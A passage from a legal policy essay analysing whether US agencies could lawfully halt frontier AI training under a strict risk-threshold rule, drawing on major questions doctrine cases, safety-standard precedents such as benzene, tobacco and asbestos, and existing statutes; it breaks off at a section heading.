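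The eviction case is a bigger problem for an agency whose statute uses the word "necessary". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which issued the ban, had power to make rules it judged "necessary" to stop disease spreading between states. The Supreme Court asked whether a power broad enough to ban evictions would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick, or make manufacturers give people computers so they could work from home. The government had pointed to no limit beyond the CDC's own judgment of what was necessary.

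A new act calling for "standards necessary for the safety" of AI would raise the same questions. The agency's lawyer would need to name a training run that the agency could not stop, or at least a finding it would have to make before stopping one. If the act defined an unacceptable risk or required the agency to weigh costs, the lawyer could cite that provision. If the act said only "necessary", the lawyer would have difficulty giving a convincing answer.

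The agency has one good reply, which is that its rule would be more direct than the CDC's eviction moratorium. The CDC lost partly because evictions affect disease only indirectly, because some evicted tenants might move to another state while infected. The majority contrasted this with fumigation and the other measures in the statute, which attack the disease itself. A limit on training is more like those measures, since it acts on the model that might cause the harm.

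Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that quarantines, which everyone accepted the CDC could impose, arguably restrict people more than a ban on evictions does. The majority was not persuaded. An agency with an undisputed power to recall a dangerous AI model therefore could not assume that it also had the supposedly milder power to delay training one.

### The $1,000 liquor license

The Alabama case that Gorsuch cited in 2026 comes closer to the example rule than any of these, because the town of Cahaba undoubtedly had the power to license liquor sellers. When the legislature granted the town's charter in 1819, a tavern license in a town cost $20 and also covered selling liquor, but Cahaba charged fifty times as much.

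In *Ex parte Burnett*, the Supreme Court of Alabama called a $1,000 fee "in its nature prohibitory". It reached that conclusion mainly by comparing the fee with the ordinary one, even though one seller had paid the $1,000 and "driven a prosperous business". On this reasoning, if one unusually rich company managed to comply with the agency's rule, other developers could still argue that the rule was a ban.

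A modern federal court might not go that far, because a fee that one business can pay at a profit looks more like an expensive license than a prohibition. The judges did not explain how to distinguish the two. They said only that a town could charge more than the state did, as long as the fee was not prohibitory.

The judges' answer to the town's request for a rehearing is more useful to developers. They wrote that the town had to provide "some legal mode by which a retailer may obtain a license" before punishing anyone for selling without one. The example rule also lacks such a mode, because it offers approval only on terms that no developer can meet.

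The decision also shows that, to win, an agency would need a statute granting the power its rule exercises in effect. The same court had held in similar cases that two other Alabama towns, Marion and Livingston, could prohibit liquor sales because their charters gave them that right. The judges used the effect of Cahaba's fee to identify the kind of power the town was using, then checked whether its charter granted that power.

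Part of the judges' reasoning would not apply to a new AI safety act. They noted that Alabama's legislature had treated selling liquor as a legitimate trade and a source of revenue, and had shown little sign of considering it dangerous to health or public order. They therefore concluded that the town's general power to protect health and order did not cover liquor sales. Developers could make the same argument against a rule based on an old, general statute, because Congress has passed no law that treats frontier training as dangerous. The argument would be much weaker if Congress passed an act because it thought advanced AI was dangerous.

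### The carbon-capture rule

The agency's best precedent involves the same section of the Clean Air Act as the Clean Power Plan. In 2024 the EPA based a new power plant rule on carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust so it can be stored underground. Coal plants had to either meet the resulting limits by 2032 or close by 2039, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court refuses to halt EPA power plant emissions rule*.

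States and companies said this was the Clean Power Plan again, because the technology did not yet work on a large commercial scale and coal plants would have to shut. *Supreme Court allows EPA emissions rule to stand while litigation continues* (Howe, 2024) quotes a brief in which Ohio compared the rule to an 1840 law on incandescent light bulbs and, less favorably, to Betamax, the home-video format that lost out to VHS.

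In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2024), three D.C. Circuit judges refused the challengers' request to suspend the rule while the case went on. They addressed the major questions doctrine in one sentence, reasoning that the EPA had claimed only the power to set limits using measures that make a plant run more cleanly, which "falls well within EPA's bailiwick". None of the judges noted a dissent, including Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee.

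The judges treated the argument about whether carbon capture worked as a separate matter. They considered it under the question of whether the EPA had acted arbitrarily in finding the technology "adequately demonstrated", and thought the challengers were unlikely to win on that either. An agency defending the example rule would want a court to take the same approach. Its lawyers would say that developers' complaints about feasibility concern the quality of the agency's reasoning, not how much power Congress granted.

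The order offers only limited support because it is three pages long and the judges wrote it before full briefing. In October 2024 the Supreme Court also declined to suspend the rule, but Kavanaugh, joined by Gorsuch, wrote that the challengers would probably succeed on at least some of their claims. He voted against suspending it because the challengers did not yet have to begin work on compliance. The appeals court put the case on hold after the change of administration in 2025, and that June the EPA proposed to repeal the rule.

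The example rule also differs from the EPA's because it is assumed that nobody can comply with it. The EPA maintained that plants could install carbon capture and keep running, and the judges found that the record probably supported this. The order describes ordinary EPA business as making a plant "operate more cleanly", which does not describe a rule that leaves a plant no lawful way to operate.

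### Car emissions and the "electric-car mandate"

The EPA's disputed 2024 rule on car emissions falls somewhere between the two power-plant rules. It tightened the limits on the average carbon dioxide that a manufacturer's new cars could emit. By 2032 the industry average was to fall to about 85 grams per mile, which no car running only on gasoline could achieve. The agency projected that battery-electric cars might make up as much as 56 percent of new sales by then, though it also described ways to comply with fewer of them and more hybrids.

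Republican-led states and fuel producers called this an electric-car mandate. They argued that a manufacturer could lower its fleet average enough only by selling different cars, just as a coal company could comply with the Clean Power Plan only by moving production elsewhere. The EPA answered that it had used fleet averages for decades, that a battery, like a catalytic converter, is a technology fitted to the vehicle, and that each company could choose its own mix of cars.

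Both descriptions were accurate. The rule did not set a market share for electric cars, the kind of requirement Roberts had objected to in the Clean Power Plan. But the EPA knew roughly what share would result, and the limits made sense only if the actual share came close to that. Courts had not settled the question when the EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles in 2026, relying partly on the major questions doctrine.

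A court is not bound by an agency's opinion about its own power, whether the agency claims the power or disclaims it, so the repeal does not show that the challengers were right. But citing the doctrine to justify a repeal has worked before. The EPA did so when it repealed the Clean Power Plan in 2019. The appeals court rejected the EPA's reading of the statute, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *West Virginia*.

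A carmaker could comply with the car rule by selling more of a product it already knew how to make, but no large model that an AI developer might train would satisfy the example rule. If judges were willing to call the car rule a mandate, they would have little difficulty calling the example rule a ban.

### What the example rule would cost

A low estimate can start with the cost of the computing that the rule would prevent. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at full speed. Training usually gets less than half of that, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable working figure. A run of 10^27 operations, the example rule's threshold, would then take

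10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds,

or about 700 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $1.4 billion. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic might reduce the bill to around $500 million. If five developers each gave up one such run a year, the total would be between $2.5 billion and $7 billion a year. Larger runs would cost more.

Planned spending on training can count as a cost of the rule, even though a company that cancels a training run keeps the money. Developers would spend it only if they expected the finished model to earn more, so the figure is a rough minimum for what they think they would lose. The Court was no more exact when it used rental aid as a stand-in for landlords' losses.

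The high estimate uses the investment that depends on continued progress in AI. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), gives the capital spending plans of the four largest investors for 2026:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
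| Total | Up to $740 billion |

That total is well above the $430 billion in the student-loan case, but it considerably overstates the rule's effect. The money pays for Amazon's warehouses and data centers, and much of the computing capacity will run existing models or ordinary cloud services, which the rule doesn't restrict. The agency would certainly point this out. But even if only a tenth of the spending depended on training more capable models, that would be $74 billion, still more than the Court counted in the eviction case.

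The low estimate of $2.5 billion a year is probably large enough too, though less clearly. It matches the compliance costs in *West Virginia*, but plenty of routine environmental rules also cost billions. A developer who could show only that much would have to rely more on the rule's other features, such as its novelty and the fact that it stops an entire activity. Even so, few judges are likely to consider stopping the most advanced AI work a minor matter, because politicians of both parties treat AI as central to the economy and national security.

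The agency might reply that preventing a catastrophe would justify the rule's economic cost. That is a reason to adopt the rule, but it does not make the question less major. The Court treated the student-loan plan as major even though borrowers would have gained what the Treasury lost. In the tariff case, the government argued that a statute meant for very serious problems deserved a broad reading. Roberts answered, in the part of his opinion that only three justices signed, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Emphasizing the danger to humanity would also make the decision sound more like one that belonged to Congress.

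### The agency's best reply

The agency would do better to concede that the stakes are high and argue that setting limits on risk is a safety agency's ordinary job. Under the example rule, the agency evaluates one developer and one training run at a time, does not favor any company over its competitors, and does not set a quota for how much AI the country should have. On this view, the rule resembles the carbon-capture rule, not the Clean Power Plan, in which the EPA was rearranging an entire market.

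Parts of this are persuasive. In *West Virginia*, the Court stressed that the EPA was working outside its field. The agency had admitted, when asking Congress for money, that predicting trends across the power grid took expertise it had not traditionally needed. A new AI safety agency would not have this problem, since its purpose would be to judge whether models are dangerous. Roberts's footnote about plants that "effectively cease to exist" is also less damaging than it sounds, because it concerned existing plants, whereas the example rule prevents new training runs and lets companies keep selling the models they have.

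An agency relying on a general statute would have a much weaker claim to expertise. A product-safety or export-control office has little experience of judging untrained AI models, and nothing in its statute suggests that it should acquire any. Roberts also rejected the idea that a method falls within an agency's field because it serves a worthwhile goal. He observed that nobody would expect the Department of Homeland Security to make trade policy, even if doing so reduced illegal immigration.

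Even a specialist agency would have trouble defending how strict its limit was. Measuring a model's risk is a technical matter, but deciding that the country should do without more capable models until someone can prove a one-in-a-million figure also involves economic growth, medical research and military competition with China. In *West Virginia*, Roberts thought Congress would want to make such "basic and consequential tradeoffs" itself. The agency could answer that every safety limit involves a tradeoff, and Kagan would probably agree. But most limits allow the regulated activity to continue, so the tradeoff is over how safe it must be, whereas here it is over whether the activity should continue at all.

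Reviewing developers one at a time does not solve this problem either, since Cahaba also dealt with liquor sellers one at a time. If every application must fail for the same reason, a court has little cause to treat the refusals as separate decisions about individual companies.

The agency would have a stronger case if the rule required a yearly risk below one in a thousand and accepted expert estimates where historical data were missing, and if the agency could name two developers likely to qualify within a year. The carbon-capture order would then be a much better precedent, and under a new AI safety act the agency might well persuade a court that this was ordinary regulation. Those two developers could also resume training, so the rule would no longer halt it.

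## How courts have treated safety standards that amount to a ban

Since the 1970s, makers of cars, cigarettes, chemicals and e-cigarettes have gone to court over safety tests they could not pass, with mixed results. None of their cases matches the example rule exactly, but they give a fair idea of how judges react when a demand for proof of safety shuts an activity down.

### Tobacco, which nobody could prove safe

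In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The agency then banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising, but left cigarettes on the market for adults.

Tobacco companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained why in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000):

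1. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, any drug or device the FDA regulates has to be safe for its intended use. The FDA may approve a device in the riskiest class only if someone shows a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe.
2. The FDA had found tobacco unsafe and blamed it for more than 400,000 deaths a year. In 1972 an FDA commissioner had told Congress that if the agency had power over cigarettes, they would have to leave the market "because it would be impossible to prove they were safe".
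3. If the act covered tobacco, the FDA would therefore have to ban it, whether or not the agency wanted to.
4. Congress had ruled out a ban. Since 1965 it had passed six laws on smoking and health, dealing with matters such as warning labels and advertising, and all of them assumed that sales would continue.
5. The FDA could neither approve tobacco nor ban it, so tobacco did not fit the act, and the agency had no power over it at all.

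O'Connor added that this was "hardly an ordinary case". She was confident that Congress would not have handed over a decision of such economic and political significance "in so cryptic a fashion". The Court later relied on that passage in developing the major questions doctrine.

Justice Stephen Breyer replied for the dissenters that the FDA could choose a milder remedy, because the section on banning devices says only that the agency "may" start proceedings. If a mildly addictive sleeping pill turned out to be dangerous, he reasoned, a warning might save more lives than a sudden ban that drove users to something worse on the black market. In his example, smoking kills four people in a thousand without regulation, two under a ban that creates a black market, and one under sensible restrictions. He could not see why Congress would make the FDA choose the ban. According to CancerNetwork's report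 *FDA Has No Power to Regulate Tobacco*, he argued that even if Congress had required a ban, that would limit only the agency's choice of remedy and would not remove its power over tobacco.

O'Connor answered that the act concerns whether a product is safe for the person using it, not which government policy does the least harm overall. Chemotherapy drugs are poisonous but meet that standard because, for some patients, the benefit outweighs the danger. The FDA had found no such benefit in cigarettes.

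Her reasoning would weaken the case of an agency that based the example rule on a general product-safety law. The rule lets companies keep selling their existing models, but developers could argue that nobody has proved those models meet the one-in-a-million safety standard either. If the law required that proof, the agency would have to take them off the market, and a judge would doubt that Congress had meant to authorize that in a law that never mentions AI. If the law allows different standards for different products, the agency could reasonably answer that it has made a finding only about larger models.

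Breyer's sleeping pill example could also help developers, because a US halt might be the more dangerous remedy if it moved training to countries with weaker safeguards.

### Whether Congress has treated AI like tobacco

The fourth step of O'Connor's argument is hard to repeat for AI, because Congress has passed no comparable set of laws on the dangers of frontier training. It has passed laws that encourage AI, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which commits the government to keeping the country's lead in research. Developers would cite that act as evidence that Congress wants the work to continue. But Congress often promotes a technology while restricting it, as in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which encourages nuclear power and requires a license for every reactor.

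The FDA and its predecessor had also disclaimed power over ordinary tobacco products since 1914, and Congress knew this when it wrote its tobacco laws. No agency has spent decades telling Congress that it cannot regulate AI. The June 2026 executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, but it came from a president rather than an agency, and Congress has not legislated in reliance on it.

Developers would also get little help from *Brown & Williamson* if they pointed to the stalled Senate talks on AI safety. Congress had rejected several bills that would have given the FDA power over tobacco, but O'Connor said she was not relying on those failures and relied instead on the laws Congress had passed.

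This weakness would have mattered more in 2000, when Chevron deference meant the tobacco companies had to show that Congress had denied the FDA authority over tobacco. Today the agency would need clear authorization from Congress for a halt, so developers would not have to show that Congress had ruled one out.

### Benzene and the burden of proof

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once tried to count missing evidence against companies, much as the example rule does. In 1978 it cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked the chemical to leukemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, it presumed that no level was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set the limit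 as low as the industry could manage.

The statute in the Benzene case defined a workplace standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A new act calling for "standards necessary for the safety" of AI would use much the same language, so the case is the closest precedent for a rule under that act.

The Supreme Court rejected OSHA's limit on workplace benzene exposure in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before issuing a standard, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. Stevens refused to assume, without a "clear mandate", that Congress had given the agency "unprecedented power over American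 industry". Industry used thousands of known or suspected carcinogens, so OSHA could have applied the policy behind the benzene limit almost anywhere. That limit alone required about $266 million in capital spending to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

No opinion had five votes. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of Stevens's opinion, giving those parts four votes. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left a hard choice to OSHA. The other four justices dissented. Powell did not join the section requiring OSHA to prove that a significant risk was more likely than not, which had only three votes, but he joined a passage concluding that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level existed. Later courts have followed the significant-risk requirement.

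Developers would say that the example rule repeats OSHA's mistake, because the agency sets a limit and then leaves companies to prove they are below it. They could also cite Stevens's view that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be significant. One in a million is halfway between those two risks on a logarithmic scale.

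Industry's own estimate for benzene was at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or

2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) ≈ 1 in 90,000

per worker per year. That is about eleven times the figure in the example rule, but the two numbers measure different things. The benzene figure is one worker's chance of dying, and the example rule's figure is the chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a one-in-a-million yearly chance amounts to an expected 100 deaths a year from each model. A court could easily call that significant.

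The agency would have a harder time showing that a planned training run carries a risk of that size. But in the Benzene case, Stevens said that OSHA could rely on reputable scientific opinion and err on the side of protecting workers too much. Powell would have accepted expert judgment where nobody could make a reasonable numerical estimate. An agency acting under a new AI safety act could therefore start with a finding, backed by experts, that training above 10^27 operations poses a significant risk, which would avoid the error that led the Court to reject the benzene rule.

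A finding of significant risk would not settle whether the agency may halt training. Stevens observed that Congress had refused to let the Secretary of Labor, whose department includes OSHA, shut plants unilaterally over an imminent danger. Chief Justice Warren Burger, speaking only for himself, wrote that "regulation must not strangle human activity in the search for the impossible", and developers would certainly quote him. The example rule is stricter than the benzene limit, which employers could have met at considerable cost.

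### Closing some firms without wrecking the industry

When Congress was writing OSHA's statute in 1970, Senator Peter Dominick warned that an early draft demanded so much safety that it could "close every business in this nation". He said the most protective standard would often be "the prohibition of the occupation itself". Congress responded partly by emphasizing that limits on toxic substances should protect workers only "to the extent feasible".

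Justice William Brennan read those words literally in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). "Feasible" means "capable of being done", so OSHA did not have to show that a standard's benefits justified its costs, but it could not demand something unachievable. The Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease. OSHA had rejected a union request to halve the proposed limit because the industry lacked the technology to comply, and it had set looser limits for weaving, where dust controls might not work even with massive spending. It expected some marginal employers to shut down, but not the whole industry.

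The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had worked out a more detailed test in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, a 1980 case about lead. A later D.C. Circuit opinion from 1991 sets out the two parts:

- A standard is technologically feasible if there is a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can develop and install controls that meet it in most of its operations. The technology can be new, but someone must at least have conceived it. OSHA may rely on what the most advanced plants have achieved, even if they achieved it only some of the time.
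- A standard is economically feasible if its costs are unlikely to threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure. It may still ruin some marginal firms.

The lead standard cut the limit from 200 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 50. The judges accepted OSHA's evidence for ten industries and sent the agency back for better evidence on 38 others. As OSHA reported in the Federal Register in January 1981, they suspended only the requirement that those 38 industries meet the limit through engineering and work practices alone, rather than striking down the standard. In the meantime, employers could meet the limit partly with respirators. OSHA was still adjusting the standard in 1990, when it set a limit of 75 micrograms for foundries with fewer than 20 employees and kept 50 for larger ones.

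Although the technological test is lenient, the example rule would fail it because no developer has met the standard for any model. The outcome of the economic test is less clear because it depends on how the industry is defined. AI companies in general would survive, because they could keep selling their existing models, but frontier developers would lose the activity that sets them apart. OSHA's separate limit for small foundries gives developers some support for defining the industry narrowly.

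These tests come from the word "feasible", which a new AI act might not contain. Including the word would help the agency answer a major questions challenge, because the statute would then limit its power in a way judges know how to enforce. But the agency could no longer use the act to stop training altogether. Omitting the word would avoid that restriction but raise Stevens's question about how far the power extends.

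The respirators also suggest a weaker rule that might survive. Until developers can produce the required proof, the agency could let them train under strict containment with outside monitors present. This would seriously restrict training without halting it.

### Requiring technology that does not exist

Congress may deliberately set a standard that no company can yet meet. In 1970 it ordered a 90 percent cut in two kinds of car exhaust pollution by the 1975 model year, hoping the deadline would force manufacturers to invent a solution. It also let manufacturers ask the EPA to suspend the standards for a year if they could show, among other things, that they had tried in good faith to meet them and that effective technology was not available.

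The EPA refused such requests in 1972, and the manufacturers sued. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency without ordering a suspension. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, the manufacturers had shown that the technology was probably unavailable, and the EPA had failed to rebut their evidence. The agency had relied on its own predictions of how cars would perform, and the judges wanted a better explanation of why they were reliable. The judges also considered that wrongly refusing the suspension could disrupt a huge industry and eliminate many jobs, while wrongly granting it would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year.

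The EPA then granted the delay and set interim limits. Manufacturers met the limits for the 1975 and 1976 models by using catalytic converters, according to a June 1975 White House paper. So the pressure from Congress produced new technology, though later than planned.

Eight years later, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (also summarized in the Environmental Law Reporter), the same court upheld the EPA's 1980 limits on soot from diesel cars, which carmakers had to meet by 1985. The agency had to identify the main engineering steps that remained and give plausible reasons for thinking that companies could complete them in time, but it did not have to show that a finished device existed. An AI agency might be able to list some steps, such as better tests for dangerous behavior, but it could not honestly say when they would lead to a credible one-in-a-million estimate.

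*International Harvester* is most relevant to a moratorium statute in which Congress itself writes the one-in-a-million standard. In that case, Congress had set both the 90 percent cut and the deadline, so nobody could accuse the EPA of seizing the power to stop car production. Under a general statute or a new AI safety act, the agency itself would have chosen a standard that developers couldn't meet.

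Weighing the harm of stopping a safe training run against the harm of allowing a dangerous one could favor either side. Developers would point to the lost investment and research. The agency would answer that a year of extra pollution is a minor harm compared with an irreversible catastrophe. If the judges took that danger seriously, the comparison would favor caution.

### The asbestos ban

An agency can lose in court even when its power to ban is undisputed. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA prohibit a chemical that posed an unreasonable risk, if it used the "least burdensome" measure that adequately protected against that risk. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in stages.

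The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but found that the EPA had mainly compared a total ban with no further regulation, without properly examining options in between, such as warning labels or limits on how people used the products. The agency also had not looked closely enough at the dangers of substitutes, including replacement brake linings that might make cars less safe. By the EPA's own figures, the ban on asbestos pipe would cost between $43 million and $76 million for each life saved.

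The judges did not rule out banning a product that had no substitute, but they said the EPA would have a heavy burden to show that no lesser restriction would be adequate. Developers would argue that frontier training also has no substitute, since a smaller model cannot fully replace a more capable one.

The comparison depends on the "least burdensome" requirement, which Congress removed in 2016. A new AI act might not include a similar requirement, and other courts might not have examined the EPA's cost estimates as severely as the Fifth Circuit did. Still, the case shows that a clear power to prohibit may not be enough. The EPA had that power and a great deal of evidence of harm, but it lost because it had not explained why it rejected milder measures.

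### Flavored e-cigarettes

The best modern precedent for an agency defending such a rule involves a ban that resulted from repeated refusals to authorize products. A 2009 statute prohibits companies from selling a new tobacco product without the FDA's authorization. The FDA must refuse unless the applicant shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 the FDA applied this requirement to e-cigarettes.

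The law firm Carlton Fields writes in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* that the FDA denied "millions" of applications for flavored products. The total is large partly because each combination of flavor and nicotine strength needs its own authorization. By January 2025 the FDA had authorized 30 tobacco-flavored and four menthol e-cigarettes, but none in dessert, candy or fruit flavors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*.

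Two of the rejected companies, which sold flavored liquids such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry", had applied in September 2020 with existing studies and with plans to keep their products away from children. According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the case, the FDA announced a new study requirement for flavored products in August 2021 and soon afterwards rejected the two companies' applications for lack of evidence.

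The full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies. It thought the FDA had sent them on a "wild goose chase" by changing the evidence it wanted after they applied and then ignoring the marketing plans it had told them mattered. Seven other appeals courts had rejected similar challenges, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Defers to Agency Decision-Making in FDA's Denial*.

In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision. Justice Alito conceded that companies might have expected the FDA to apply a less demanding standard of proof, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court backs FDA in flavored e-cigarette denials* (2025). But he found that the FDA had not improperly changed its position on the scientific evidence. The Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the agency's failure to read the marketing plans had made any difference.

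An agency with an approval statute for AI could cite this decision for two points. The FDA did not have to show that each flavored liquid was dangerous, because Congress had put the burden of proof on the applicant. The justices also did not treat the FDA's unbroken series of refusals for sweet flavors as evidence that it had secretly imposed a ban.

The Court considered only whether the FDA had acted arbitrarily, however, and did not rule on other possible challenges under the tobacco statute or the Administrative Procedure Act. The FDA had also approved 34 products, so a company could see what a successful application looked like and could stay in business by selling tobacco-flavored products. Under the example rule, no application would succeed. Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* (2025) quotes Justice Sotomayor, who stressed that the FDA had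 given companies "some flexibility" about the evidence they could use. An AI agency that rejected every kind of evidence would be harder to defend.

### What separated the standards that survived

| Case | Who had to prove what | Could companies comply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions (1973) | Congress made manufacturers prove that technology was unavailable | Not by the deadline | Sent back to the EPA |
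| Benzene (1980) | OSHA made industry prove a safe level | Yes, at high cost | OSHA lost |
| Lead (1980) | OSHA had to prove feasibility | Shown for 10 industries, not for 38 others | Mostly upheld |
| Cotton dust (1981) | OSHA had to prove feasibility | Most of the industry could | OSHA won |
| Asbestos (1991) | The EPA had to justify a ban | Only by giving up asbestos | EPA mostly lost |
| Tobacco (2000) | The drug law required proof of safety but did not name tobacco | No | FDA lost |
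| Flavored e-cigarettes (2025) | Congress made sellers of tobacco products prove their case | Not with sweet flavors | FDA mostly won |

Companies' ability to comply only partly explains these rulings. OSHA lost the Benzene case even though employers could have met the exposure limit, and the FDA won in 2025 even though it had not approved any sweet-flavored e-cigarettes. Feasibility decided the lead and cotton-dust cases because Congress had written a feasibility requirement into the statute.

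The two FDA cases are the most useful to compare because they involved the same agency and the same addictive ingredient. In both, the law required proof of safety or public benefit that companies struggled to provide. The FDA lost when it relied on a general drug law from 1938 and won when it relied on a 2009 statute written for tobacco. The justices and the legal question had also changed, among other things, so the difference in statutes may not fully explain the outcomes. Still, an agency that based the example rule on a general statute would be in much the same position as the FDA in 1996.

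A new AI safety act would put the agency in a position closer to OSHA's. For its rule to have a good chance of surviving, the agency would probably need to find a significant risk before acting, explain why milder measures would not work, and leave developers some way to continue, such as training under containment. The lead standard survived years of litigation partly because it had such flexibility. Adding it to the example rule would make the agency's case much stronger, but the rule would no longer halt frontier training.

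## Whether any existing statute could support a halt

The five existing laws that an agency would most plausibly use for the example rule concern workplaces, unfair business practices, defense supplies, foreign property and exports. None is likely to support a halt to training inside the United States.

The government came closest to a halt with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, but that order stopped people from using finished models, not from training new ones.

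| Statute | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act (1970) | "safe or healthful employment and places of employment" | Hazards to workers |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Business conduct that harms consumers |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | "allocate materials, services, and facilities" | Defense orders, scarce supplies and information about industry |
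| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" | Foreign property during an emergency |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | "export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" | Goods, software and technology going to foreign places or people |

### Workers and consumers

OSHA can issue an emergency standard without first taking public comment if workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or "new hazards". A very capable model might be a new hazard, but in the 2022 case about vaccination at larger employers, the Supreme Court distinguished the dangers of a particular job from those everyone faces. It accepted that OSHA could regulate researchers who work with the COVID-19 virus, since they are more likely than other people to catch it. The model would threaten its developer's employees no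 more than anyone else, so OSHA would have trouble describing the example rule as protection for workers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a somewhat better claim, because it oversees most industries and its job includes preventing harm to consumers. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models developed from its users' photos. But that order remedied one company's deception after the fact.

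Since 1994, the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The word "likely" is a serious obstacle because a model with a one-in-500,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would fail the example rule, and few people would call a catastrophe at those odds likely.

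The FTC could answer that when the possible harm is enormous, a small probability is enough. It made a similar argument in 2016 against LabMD, a medical-testing company that had exposed patients' records. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the FTC's order and doubted that a harm with a low probability could count as "likely". It later threw out the order as too vague, without settling what "likely" means.

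A nationwide rule would be even harder to defend. In 2024 a federal district court in Texas set aside the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, finding that the agency's authority over competition did not let it issue that kind of rule. The decision does not prevent the FTC from using its separate power to make consumer-protection rules. But it would have to show that the practice it wanted to regulate was widespread, and follow a longer procedure than most agencies do.

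### Supplies for defense

In October 2023, President Biden ordered AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. The order relied on the government's power under the Defense Production Act to collect information from industry, and it did not require developers to get permission before starting a run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

To stop training, an agency would need the Act's stronger power to "allocate" resources for the national defense. Officials have used that power to forbid an entire activity. In October 1950, early in the Korean War, they barred construction of new places of amusement to keep building materials available for defense.

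The example rule would not free up resources in the same way. A developer that could not start a large training run could use the same chips for smaller runs or to serve its customers, and the military would gain nothing. The agency could instead reserve the chips for defense work, but that would be a different rule, which officials would have to justify by military need.

Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Act also requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without causing serious hardship in that market. Most of the Act is temporary, so this power lapses unless Congress renews it.

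### Foreign property in an emergency

An agency trying to stop training would have an easier time showing that the emergency act grants the necessary power than the government had in the tariff case, because the act lets the president "prohibit" the "use" of property. It would be harder to show that a foreign country or national has an interest in that property, as the act requires. The emergency must also arise at least in substantial part outside the United States.

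These conditions could be met if a company controlled by a hostile government rented American chips to train a model. They fit an American developer using its own chips much less well. The government might point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but most large American companies have some. If that were enough, a president could use the Act to shut down almost any of them in an emergency, and a court would expect Congress to have granted that power far more clearly.

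The Act also bars the president from using it to control "informational materials". Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers emergency powers a weaker basis than export law for the June order against Anthropic. The essay also finds a 2019 emergency order on communications technology a poor fit, because that order was meant for imports.

### Exports and training

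The Export Control Reform Act covers sending goods, software or technology out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Officials call such a release a "deemed export" because they treat it as an export to that person's home country. The Act also uses the term "in-country transfer", which refers to a change of user or use within a foreign country and so does not include transfers between Americans inside the United States.

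A developer that trains a model in Texas with American staff and keeps it on its own servers therefore exports nothing. The Act also regulates some conduct by Americans that involves no export, but the subjects it lists, such as nuclear explosives, chemical weapons and foreign military intelligence, do not include frontier training.

Commerce could come closer to stopping training by restricting foreign employees' access to model weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export law because anyone who has them can run their own copy of the model. He warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix a model's problems and make it much harder for American companies to recruit foreign talent. The control could seriously slow a laboratory that depends on foreign researchers, but its other staff could still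 train models.

### The order that took two models offline

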